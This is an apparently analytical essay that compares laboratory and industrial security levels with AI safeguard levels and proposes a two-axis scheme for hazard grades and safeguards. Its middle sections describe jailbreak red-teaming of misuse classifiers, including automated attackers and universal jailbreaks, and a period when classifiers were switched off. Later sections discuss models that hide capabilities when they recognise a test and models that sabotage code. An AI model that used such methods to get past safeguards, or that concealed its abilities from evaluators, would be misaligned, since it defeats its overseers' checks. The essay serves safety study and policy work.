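IEC 62443 is the international standard for securing industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as production lines and power stations. Its four security levels, SL1 to SL4, are based on the attackers they protect against. RAND's levels are too, and use the same abbreviation, but their definitions are different. The *Security Lifecycles whitepaper* from ISAGCA, an industry alliance, describes SL1 as protection against casual or accidental violations, and SL4 as protection against highly motivated attackers with extended resources and specialist skills.

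According to IEC, which publishes the standard, the owner divides a system into zones of equipment grouped by risk, then sets target levels based on the threats. Each level covers seven categories of security, so it is really a list of seven numbers. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2) as an example for one zone, and distinguishes three kinds of list:

- The target level is what the risk analysis calls for.
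- The capability level is the most that the components or the system can provide.
- The achieved level is what the finished installation provides in its actual conditions.

In the notation used for pathogens, the target is R and the achieved level is A. The capability level needs a new letter, D, for what the design can do. An invented example with three of the seven categories shows why it helps to record all three levels:

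| Category | Target (R) | Capability (D) | Achieved (A) | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of logins | 3 | 3 | 1 | Replace the factory passwords that the installer left in place |
| Limits on data flow | 3 | 2 | 2 | Buy better equipment, or put a firewall in front of it |
| Response to incidents | 2 | 3 | 2 | Nothing |

The data-flow equipment is set up correctly but was never good enough. An owner could find this by comparing the target with the supplier's brochure, but that comparison would not show that the login equipment, which is good enough, is badly set up. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), which calls D the "design" level, requires additional measures if either D or A does not match the target. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* makes the owner responsible for the final check that the achieved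 level equals or exceeds the target.

Suppliers can establish D without seeing the plant. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019), the part of the standard with the detailed technical requirements, defines only capability levels, not target or achieved levels. A product certificate is therefore evidence about D, and somebody has to inspect the installation to find A.

### Commissioning a BSL-3 laboratory

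For a new BSL-3 laboratory, R comes from the risk assessment, D from the architect's drawings and A from tests of the finished rooms. BMBL calls for staff to verify and document the facility's design and operation before work begins, then to test it every year and after any significant modification. The main tests are roughly these:

| Feature | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of airflow | Release smoke at the door and read the pressure gauge | Smoke drifts into the laboratory |
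| Exhaust filters, where fitted | Release fine oil droplets on one side and scan the other with a detector | No more than about 0.01 percent gets through at any point |
| Ventilated cabinets | Measure the air speed at the front opening, watch smoke there, and leak-test the filters | Air enters at about half a metre per second and no smoke comes out |
| Decontamination | Run a cycle with packets of unusually hardy bacterial spores in the load | Nothing grows from the packets afterwards |
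| Alarms | Create the fault that the alarm should detect | Staff inside and outside notice it |
| Equipment failure | Switch off the exhaust fan, then cut the power | Air does not flow out into the corridor |

The failure test often finds problems that the other tests miss. If the exhaust fan stops while the supply fan keeps running, the pressure in the room rises and pushes air out under the door. The controls therefore have to stop the supply fan quickly, and the only convincing way to check that they do is to stop the exhaust fan deliberately.

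Testers don't need to know the pathogen's risk group for any of these tests, because they use smoke, oil and harmless spores. The filter result carries over to real microbes because this type of filter catches particles according to their size, so a virus and an oil droplet of the same size have about the same chance of getting through. Manufacturers rate the filter at 99.97 percent or better for particles about 0.3 micrometres across, which are close to the hardest size to catch.

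The exception is a procedure meant to kill a particular microbe. Anyone testing it has to know which microbe is in the tube, because some microbes survive treatments that kill others.

### Pirbright in 2007 and the CDC in 2014

In August 2007, cattle near the Pirbright site in southern England caught a laboratory strain of foot-and-mouth disease. A research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared the site, which was licensed for the highest British containment category for animal pathogens. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive concluded that live virus had probably escaped in waste water. The manufacturer's first treatment did not kill all the virus, and the water then ran through old, leaking drains to a second treatment. Construction vehicles probably carried contaminated mud off the site. The disease reached eight farms or other premises before the authorities stopped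 it.

The organizations responsible had discussed replacing the drains for years. A(waste treatment) was below R(waste treatment), and smoke tests at the laboratory doors would not have revealed it. The drains were part of the containment because they could contain live virus, but people had maintained them as ordinary plumbing.

In June 2014, staff in a BSL-3 laboratory at the CDC prepared anthrax samples for colleagues in BSL-2 laboratories. They treated the bacteria with acid, put some on a culture plate, saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the samples out. About a week later, a worker noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax. Nobody became ill, and the CDC later judged it very unlikely that anyone had been exposed.

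The BSL-3 room worked as intended, but staff wrongly decided that the samples no longer needed it. They relied on a treatment that nobody had validated for anthrax spores and a test that was too short. In effect, they moved the samples to a lower hazard class, which lowered R. An AI developer would make a similar mistake by treating a model's refusals as proof that it no longer had the dangerous ability.

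### The ASL-3 safeguards assessment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out how the company would decide whether its safeguards met the ASL-3 Standard. For deployment, the safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

1. Map the ways someone could misuse the system.
2. Build several layers of defence.
3. Have testers attack it, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help.
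4. Find and repair weaknesses promptly.
5. Decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working, and keep reviewing it.
6. Set rules for trusted users.
7. Cover systems that run in a partner's environment.

The security criteria also covered threat mapping, partners' environments, alignment with established security frameworks, and audits, some of them independent. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security-related work, but that share measures effort rather than how well its systems are protected.

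Anthropic staff wrote up the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether to approve the safeguards. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. The chief executive and the officer had to approve the safeguards again at least once a year. Anthropic planned to ask outside experts for feedback but did not need their agreement.

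The policy has no equivalent of the 0.01 percent limit for a filter. Anthropic explained in a footnote that a sensible pass mark for attacks by testers would depend on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and how fast it could respond. That is reasonable, since a vulnerability that lasts an hour matters less than one that lasts a month. But without a fixed pass mark, R was undefined until somebody interpreted it.

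In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in front of them. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, including one that covered every path to harm. It chose the looser reading because, when it made the commitment, almost anyone could find a working universal jailbreak, and the standard was meant to end that.

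So the same company wrote the standard, interpreted it, built the safeguards and judged that they met it. The judgement may still be right. Without data on how often AI helps people make weapons, a made-up number would have been worse than an honest description, but "significant" is so vague that a company can easily conclude its safeguards meet the standard.

### How hard the classifiers are to get past

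Real-time classifiers, which are language models, are the main obstacle to attackers. As backup, slower monitors look for successful attacks, people can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks.

Most of the early evidence came from letting people attack prototypes:

| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers, first prototype | 405 invited; over 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
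| Public challenge, later prototype | 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions | Four answered all eight |
| Automated test of the version nearly ready for release | 10,000 examples built from known attacks on 25 biology questions | Blocked 99.7 percent |

The first total is less impressive than the number of invitations suggests, because VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* puts the active participants at nearly 185. The four who finished the public challenge needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that only one of the four winning teams had a fully universal jailbreak. Another came close, and two used different tricks for different questions. The answers were usually less detailed than those of an unguarded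 model, though this may be partly because people moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

Anthropic put different classifiers into its product. They were smaller and had to block fewer innocent requests, and Anthropic warned that they could be easier to beat. However, the release version blocked 98.3 percent of a collection of attacks that had worked in earlier tests, compared with 93.1 percent for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. Testers also found several ways past the classifiers before release, and Anthropic reported having a remedy for each. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) notes that participants moved to a new testing program on the day of the launch.

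A safeguard's effectiveness depends partly on how quickly its developers can repair it, which Anthropic also tested. The company trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the earlier half of a set of about 16,000 prompts, then tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although checking and installing it could take days.

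The repair also raised false refusals on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic reported that a later design, published in January 2026, had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on ordinary traffic and had undergone more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers. The refusal rates differ so much mainly because most customers never ask about biology. A classifier that the public rarely notices can still frustrate a virologist every day, so a false-refusal rate means little unless readers know whose questions the testers used.

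The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes universal jailbreaks in every system tested, but finding them took rapidly increasing effort. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the institute and its American counterpart tested the company's classifiers. Their teams built an automated system that refined attacks step by step and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

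### The comparison of October 2026

Anthropic has since built its own automated attacker. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared the system with people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 contests and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months.

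With an automated attack, a developer can now test each new classifier in two days, before releasing it. But the older results are less reassuring, because "at least 33 hours" described what skilled people could do by hand early in 2025. A criminal group with a comparable automated system might need much less of its own time, although it would also have to keep its accounts from being closed after the first few thousand suspicious requests. Anthropic has not yet published the details, and the contest result doesn't show how much dangerous information either side obtained.

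### Whether the classifiers are running at all

Even a strong classifier gives no protection on a route where it isn't switched on. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 report that a period with its output classifiers down would be somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available, and that it expected such periods to be rare. One such period, the eleven-month gap on the contractors' platforms, began that same month. The Next Web puts the number of conversations without the classifiers at 133 million.

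The worse risk rating that followed was retroactive, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company had therefore spent most of a year working from a rating it now thinks was too favourable.

The May 2025 report included Anthropic's plan to check for such gaps by keeping an inventory of its models on different "surfaces" and testing whether the safeguards worked consistently across them. Perhaps nobody thought of a contractor platform as a product surface, much as people at Pirbright had not thought of drains as containment. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the classifiers, but they could not have found the gap because they were attacking routes where the classifiers were on.

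A BSL-3 laboratory has a gauge at the door as well as a yearly inspection. A developer could do something similar by sending a forbidden question through every route to the model each day and raising an alarm if an answer comes back. Like the smoke test, this takes little effort, and the person running it doesn't need to know how dangerous the model is. The sealed environments used in cybersecurity tests could be checked in a similar way, by trying to load an outside web page. That check would have exposed the fault in the environment in which Claude models reached the internet by mistake, which Anthropic disclosed in July.

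### What each test can show

A filter's past performance is a good guide to its future performance. If a device fails at a fixed random rate and testers see no failures in 3,000 hours, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less often than about once in 1,000 hours (3 ÷ 3,000). The same calculation doesn't work for the 3,000 hours that invited testers spent on the first classifier, because one person may do in an evening what another can't do in a month, and once somebody finds a method, everyone who hears of it can use it immediately.

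| Test | What a pass shows | What can make the result out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Leak test of a filter | Particles of that size will not get through | Damage, wear, a bad seal |
| Forbidden question sent down every route | The classifier is switched on there | A new route, or a change to an old one |
| Collection of known attacks | The classifier stops those attacks and probably close variants | A new kind of attack |
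| Reward for human attackers | How much effort skilled people needed | Better methods, a bigger prize, more people |
| Automated attacker | The same, quickly enough to repeat for every version | Attackers with a better system |

Even collections of attacks can test the wrong thing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 arguing that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves over a long conversation.

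In 2025 Anthropic made one estimate that resembles an engineering figure. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every 5 to 10. At the upper end of that range, a known jailbreak would work against the classifiers on 73 days a year, and a laboratory whose air flowed the wrong way that often would have to close.

The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers. One escape of foot-and-mouth virus can start an outbreak, whereas Anthropic assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a flaw that is fixed after a day would give only part of that help. The classifiers can therefore fail more often than a filter and still be useful. But this argument depends on that assumption, which Anthropic admitted it was unsure about. Someone might get a complete plan in an afternoon and spend months carrying it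 out alone.

### When to call an AI safeguard level "met"

When a laboratory manager reports that a room meets BSL-3, the report mostly describes measurements that another engineer could repeat. An AI developer can make similarly checkable claims about part of a safeguard level, such as that the classifiers are on, the logs exist, and only certain people can access the weights.

For resistance to attack, saying that a safeguard meets its level is closer to a forecast. Anthropic promises to maintain the rigor of its ASL-3 protections but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This position is honest and probably the only possible one, but it means that the company promises D and considerable effort to maintain A, without promising any particular A.

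Saying only that a safeguard "met" its level leaves out this difference. It would be more useful to also state the version of the classifier, the routes it covers, the kind of attacker, the effort testers needed and the date. Other industries state such limits in a safety case, the kind of document that Google DeepMind writes for its deployments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an AI model. Its argument holds only until the model has improved by a stated amount, after which the developer has to write a new safety case. The paper also reports criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review.

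Review is currently the weaker part of checking an AI safeguard. Buhl and colleagues describe a typical process in which an independent party examines the safety case before anyone relies on it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's findings on automated research, and government institutes test the company's classifiers by attacking them, but Anthropic can declare the ASL-3 Standard met without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

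The yearly re-approval in version 2.2 also suits filters better than classifiers. A filter that passed in May will probably pass in November if nobody has damaged it, but a classifier can become inadequate the day somebody posts a new attack method, without itself changing. Now that an automated attack takes two days, a developer could repeat it every week and stop describing the level as "met" when the result changes.

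## What a two-axis scheme would change, and the case against it

A two-axis scheme records a model's hazard class and the safeguards around it separately, and states the rule that links them. It would often lead to the same decision as a single label, differing mainly when a model's dangers don't match the safeguards that come with its level. The most serious objection is that a company running the scheme alone could relax the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

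### The four parts of the scheme

In the notation used for pathogens, the parts are:

1. A published hazard profile, H. The developer grades the model for each kind of harm, using tests without safeguards, and states the date and the attacker it assumed. If the tests can't settle a grade, it publishes a range.
2. A declared context of use, W. This covers who will use the model, for what, by which route, and which tools and data the model can reach.
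3. A published rule, R = f(H, W). For each combination, it gives the deployment and security safeguards required, with a pass mark wherever someone can measure one.
4. A verification record, A. For each safeguard on each route, it gives the latest test result, the date, the version tested and the name of the tester.

The developer may go ahead in a given context only if A meets R for every safeguard. An untested safeguard counts as absent. If the rule requires a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, the developer may not use the model in that context, however good its other safeguards are.

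H stays the same across contexts because it is rated on the assumption that an attacker already has the weights. A can change even when H doesn't, for example when someone connects a new platform and forgets to add the classifiers. The developer should publish the rule f before testing a new model, since otherwise it could look at the results and then pick a rule that lets the model through.

### Two models in four settings

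Suppose a developer grades two models, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 3 on each hazard. Alder gets a 3 for chemical and biological weapons and a 1 each for cyberattack and sabotage. Birch gets a 1 for weapons, a 3 for cyberattack and a 2 for sabotage. Both would be level 3 under a single label that takes the highest grade.

The developer wrote level 3 with biology in mind. Level 3 requires weapons classifiers for all users and strong security for the weights, and it rules out publishing the weights. The classifiers and the security are both in place and working.

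The rule in the two-axis scheme is more specific:

- Before the public can use a model with a 3 for any kind of misuse, it needs classifiers that stop at least 95 percent of a standard set of attacks of that kind. Alder's weapons classifiers stop 98 percent. Birch's cyber classifiers stop 80 percent, and the engineers can't improve on this without blocking ordinary help with programming.
- Vetted specialists may work without the classifiers for their own subject if the developer secures their accounts and keeps logs, which it does.
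- If a model has a 2 or more for sabotage, the developer must monitor every session in which it can change the company's code. It currently monitors 60 percent of them.
- Nobody may publish the weights of a model with a 3 for any kind of misuse.

| Model and setting | Single label | Two-axis scheme | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, public product | Allow | Allow | Same |
| Alder, approved vaccine laboratory | Allow only with weapons classifiers on | Allow with them off | Needless restriction under the label |
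| Alder, coding agents inside the company | Allow | Allow | Same |
| Alder, published weights | Refuse | Refuse | Same |
| Birch, public product | Allow | Hold back | Dangerous model with no adequate safeguard |
| Birch, approved security firm | Allow | Allow | Same |
| Birch, coding agents inside the company | Allow | Hold back until monitoring covers every session | Gap missed by the label |
| Birch, published weights | Refuse | Refuse | Same |

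The decisions match in five of the eight cases. The worst mistake under the label is releasing Birch to the public. The level 3 safeguards all work, but they guard against a danger that Birch barely poses. The monitoring gap is easier to close, because the developer already has a monitor and only needs to run it on the remaining sessions. For the public product, the developer has to wait for better classifiers.

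A better-written label would prevent some of this. If the developer added cyber classifiers and full monitoring to level 3, the level would cover both of Birch's problems. But the developer would then have to withhold Alder from the public until the cyber classifiers improved, even though Alder is poor at hacking. It could make exceptions, as Anthropic did for trusted users under ASL-3. With enough exceptions for particular hazards and settings, the label's rules would amount to f.

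### Anthropic's three delays in November 2026

Anthropic's position in November 2026 resembled the developer's position with Birch. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he disclosed three delays. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* lists them separately, and each belongs to a different context of use:

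| What Anthropic delayed | Context | What it wanted to improve first |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Public product | Misuse classifiers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Work inside the company | Monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model, from November to January at the earliest | Training | Security of the weights, and alignment |

The first delay is the clearest case of safeguards lagging behind a known hazard. Anthropic had found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Amodei put it (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The classifiers need not have become any worse, since R rose with H and A didn't keep up.

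Outsiders could not have learned of the problem from the label "ASL-3". In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Its classifiers in November could have met that minimum and still fallen short of what Amodei wanted for more capable models, so "under ASL-3 protections" could have been true throughout. Amodei's sentence about the pause gives no figure for the higher standard and doesn't name the kind of misuse. Outsiders learned that A was below R, but not the value of either.

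Press reports also treated the delays as one. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to the model's public release, but the six weeks applied to pretraining. Nolan (2026) correctly reports a delay in training, but the headline is *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A reader could easily conclude that one finished model was waiting for one set of improvements.

Anthropic had already restricted one model by context in April. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organizations that build or maintain critical software. It was the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. The decision fits the two-axis scheme because a model can be acceptable for a vetted security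 team before anyone has safeguards good enough for the public.

In August, Anthropic had been more confident about its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. This is consistent with the November decision, because the August statement depended on A, and by November Anthropic was considering releasing more capable models.

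Nobody outside Anthropic could easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the original pretraining date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The writer still believes the company moved something, because its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A verification record could show what the classifiers had failed to do and what result would end the pause, though it would not settle whether Anthropic was right to wait.

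### The argument for keeping separate records

The argument has five premises:

1. The same model can be acceptable in one context and too dangerous in another.
2. Different hazards call for different safeguards.
3. Safeguards can improve or fail while the model stays the same.
4. People inside and outside the company make decisions based on what a developer reports about a model.
5. Keeping separate records costs less than the mistakes it prevents.

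The first three premises imply that two cases with the same label can call for opposite decisions, as Alder and Birch do in the public product. Any rule based only on the label must then give the wrong decision in one of them. The fourth premise makes this a practical problem, and the fifth is needed to conclude that developers should address it.

The first premise is well supported. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Anthropic released Fable to the public and limited Mythos to partners. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people can easily get past Fable's safeguards, releasing it could create national security risks too. So Fable's release was acceptable only as long as its safeguards worked.

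Sabotage is evidence for the second premise, because a weapons classifier does nothing to stop a model from tampering with its successor's code.

The eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors used its models without weapons classifiers support the third premise. The security issues Anthropic found in its internal systems also support it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports from the essay that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000. Many were probably minor, and Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. But A(security) was evidently lower than anyone could document before those tools existed.

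The fourth premise is true of regulators and large customers but less clearly true of the public, since the press used "ASL-3" loosely in May 2025 with little apparent harm.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Four kinds of hazard and eight settings in which a developer may keep or use a model make 32 combinations for each model. Somebody has to write a requirement for each combination and keep testing the safeguards. Many of these would take little time, since a stored model that isn't running can't answer questions about making a bomb. Developers also collect much of the material already. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with the capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk of each model it covers. The extra work would mostly be writing f and repeating tests, and no developer has published an estimate of it.

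### Whether a single label is easier to enforce

The phrase "no level 4 models without level 4 safeguards" is short enough for a law, a contract or a headline. A journalist can tell whether a company has broken that promise, whereas checking 32 combinations takes a specialist. This objection is the writer's own, but the dispute over ASL-4 is some evidence for it.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when a journalist asked about this in May 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching that level. The article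 asks what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

Anthropic could also use the change that separated models from safeguards to answer a question about a dropped promise. This is a drawback of changing terms, and it would probably recur if every developer adopted a new scheme.

The promise, however, was easy to check because it named a document and a deadline. A rule in the two-axis scheme can be easy to check too. "No public release of a model graded 3 for cyberattack until its classifiers stop 95 percent of the standard attacks" is longer than "no level 4 models", but a regulator could enforce it more easily because it includes the test. A promise of "level 4 safeguards" becomes enforceable only after somebody defines them in a long annex.

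A regulator could also keep a simple minimum under the detailed rule, as HSE does for British laboratories. For AI, a law could require strong weight security for any model with a 3 in its profile, whatever the context, and leave deployment safeguards to f. A fixed mapping from hazard to safeguards works better for theft than for other parts of the problem.

### Whether a separate rule invites weaker safeguards

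A developer that controls f can keep a model on the market without making it safer, by accepting that the hazard is high and then arguing that this context needs less protection. Critics of Anthropic have raised versions of this objection to its policies, though not to a two-axis scheme.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is probably the best evidence for their worry. In it, Anthropic states what the whole industry should do at each capability threshold, then sets out a less demanding plan for itself. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, for as long as it believes the lead lasts. In most circumstances, though, it does not bind itself to meet a requirement it acknowledges, and version 2.2 was stricter.

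Under a single label that fixes the safeguards for each grade, a company that wants to relax them can still do so by grading the model lower. Grading requires judgement about long and partly secret tests, so outsiders would find a lowered grade harder to detect than a change to a published rule. With separate records, they could see that H had stayed at 3 while R had fallen, and ask why.

But seeing a change does not stop it. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi doubts that risk reports or audits would have "teeth", and expects a company could game them if it wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with a California law, separate from its own policy, and takes this as a sign that a developer can prepare one document for the regulator and another for real use. He also reports that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed have not received the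 full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

The objection therefore succeeds against a scheme that a company writes, applies and checks by itself, so somebody else has to approve any departure from f. Anthropic's version 3.0 includes a limited form of this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risk with that of other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, but both are part of Anthropic's own governance. According to Mathur, the law that Amodei proposes would go further by letting regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release. These are three of the contexts in W, and regulators would need something like f to use that power consistently.

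### Whether hazard measurements are good enough

The third objection, also the writer's own, is that nobody can measure a model's hazards well enough to justify grading each one. A wrong grade in a neat table may mislead people more than a vague label does.

Anthropic has given good reasons to doubt its measurements. In the limitations section of its August *Risk Report*, it warns that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than it thinks. A model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company admitted in its stock-market filing that it had not always noticed promptly when its model development sped up significantly, and that it might fail to notice in future.

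Separate grades also create more chances for error. If each of four grades has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four will be right for only about 41 percent of models (0.8⁴).

A single label depends on the same tests, though, so it is open to the same errors and makes some of them harder to find. If testers wrongly give Birch a 3 for weapons, its overall level stays at 3 and nobody has a reason to check. In a profile, the wrong grade would lead to weapons classifiers that Birch doesn't need, and an engineer might well ask why.

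The scheme can also allow for uncertainty by publishing a range of grades and applying f to the top of it. A model graded "2 to 3" for weapons would get the safeguards for a 3 until further tests ruled out a 3. Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4 when it applied ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them.

This reply would fail if the honest range for every hazard were 0 to 3, because every model would then get the strictest safeguards and the profile would not affect any decision. HSE is in that position with Group E chemicals, for which it always sends the employer to a specialist. Developers can still distinguish models on weapons and cyberattack, since Anthropic found Sonnet 4 well short of a threshold that it could not rule out Opus 4 having reached. The objection is much stronger for sabotage by a model that may recognize when it is being tested. A developer might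 do better to assume a high grade for that hazard and concentrate on monitoring.

### Whether developers already do this

METR already treats capability thresholds and safeguards as separate elements in its comparison of developers' policies, and Anthropic lists them in different columns of its table. One could therefore object that the two-axis scheme only renames existing practice.

That is largely true of the first axis. Most frontier developers now test capabilities with safeguards off, and several publish the results separately for each kind of harm. Current frameworks are weaker on f and A. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 of its framework that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards such a model will need.

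Anthropic does publish parts of a verification record. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives a goal, set on 19 February, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The entry gives the target date (1 January 2027), the kind of classifier, how the company would judge success, and its "moderate confidence" of getting there. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October, so readers can compare the claimed result with the original goal.

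However, that goal was about the quality of the attack. A customer could not learn from the entry whether the biological weapons classifiers were strong enough for the next model. Nor could they learn it from Amodei's disclosure in November, because he didn't say which misuse classifiers had fallen short. Anthropic would have to add the pass mark for each context and report whether the current classifiers reached it to turn such entries into a record of A.

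So the scheme is less original than its name suggests, and a developer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind could adopt it by filling gaps in documents it already publishes. This weakens the case for a new international standard with new vocabulary, but it also means the scheme would take less work to adopt, which supports the fifth premise.

### Whether a written argument would be better than a grid

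Anthropic's move from lists of controls to written arguments in version 3.0 has precedents in other industries. Buhl and colleagues explain that energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to show that a system was safe by following set design rules. After accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, people questioned whether those rules made developers think about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as the alternative.

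A safety case has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. In a sketch of a safety case for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer has to assume the system is unsafe until they have shown by argument that it is safe.

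An argument can show how claims depend on one another, which a grid leaves out. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* rests on eight numbered claims, two of which have subclaims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which concerns H. Another is that the company would probably limit the harm from known misalignment, which concerns A. Under this claim, Anthropic treats internal and external use separately, which concerns W. A table cell marked "sabotage: 2, monitoring: yes" would not show how a weakness in one claim affects the others.

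But a long argument is hard to compare with another company's, and a reader may not notice that it omits a route to the model. A grid with a row for every route would at least have an empty row for the contractors' platform. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Developers can also use safety cases and the two-axis scheme together. Buhl and colleagues present safety cases as a complement to a developer's framework, and require the case both to justify the framework and to show that the developer followed it. In the two-axis scheme, f is the framework. A safety case could explain why 95 percent is the right pass mark for cyber classifiers, and the grid could record whether each model reaches it.

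How much reviewers should rely on the grid or on a written argument depends on the hazard. For theft and for misuse by customers, developers know the main safeguards and can test them repeatedly, so reviewers can rely mostly on the grid. For sabotage, nobody has a good standard for how much deception a monitor must catch, and the tests may be unreliable. A grid entry would then be little more than a reference to the written argument, which reviewers would have to judge directly.
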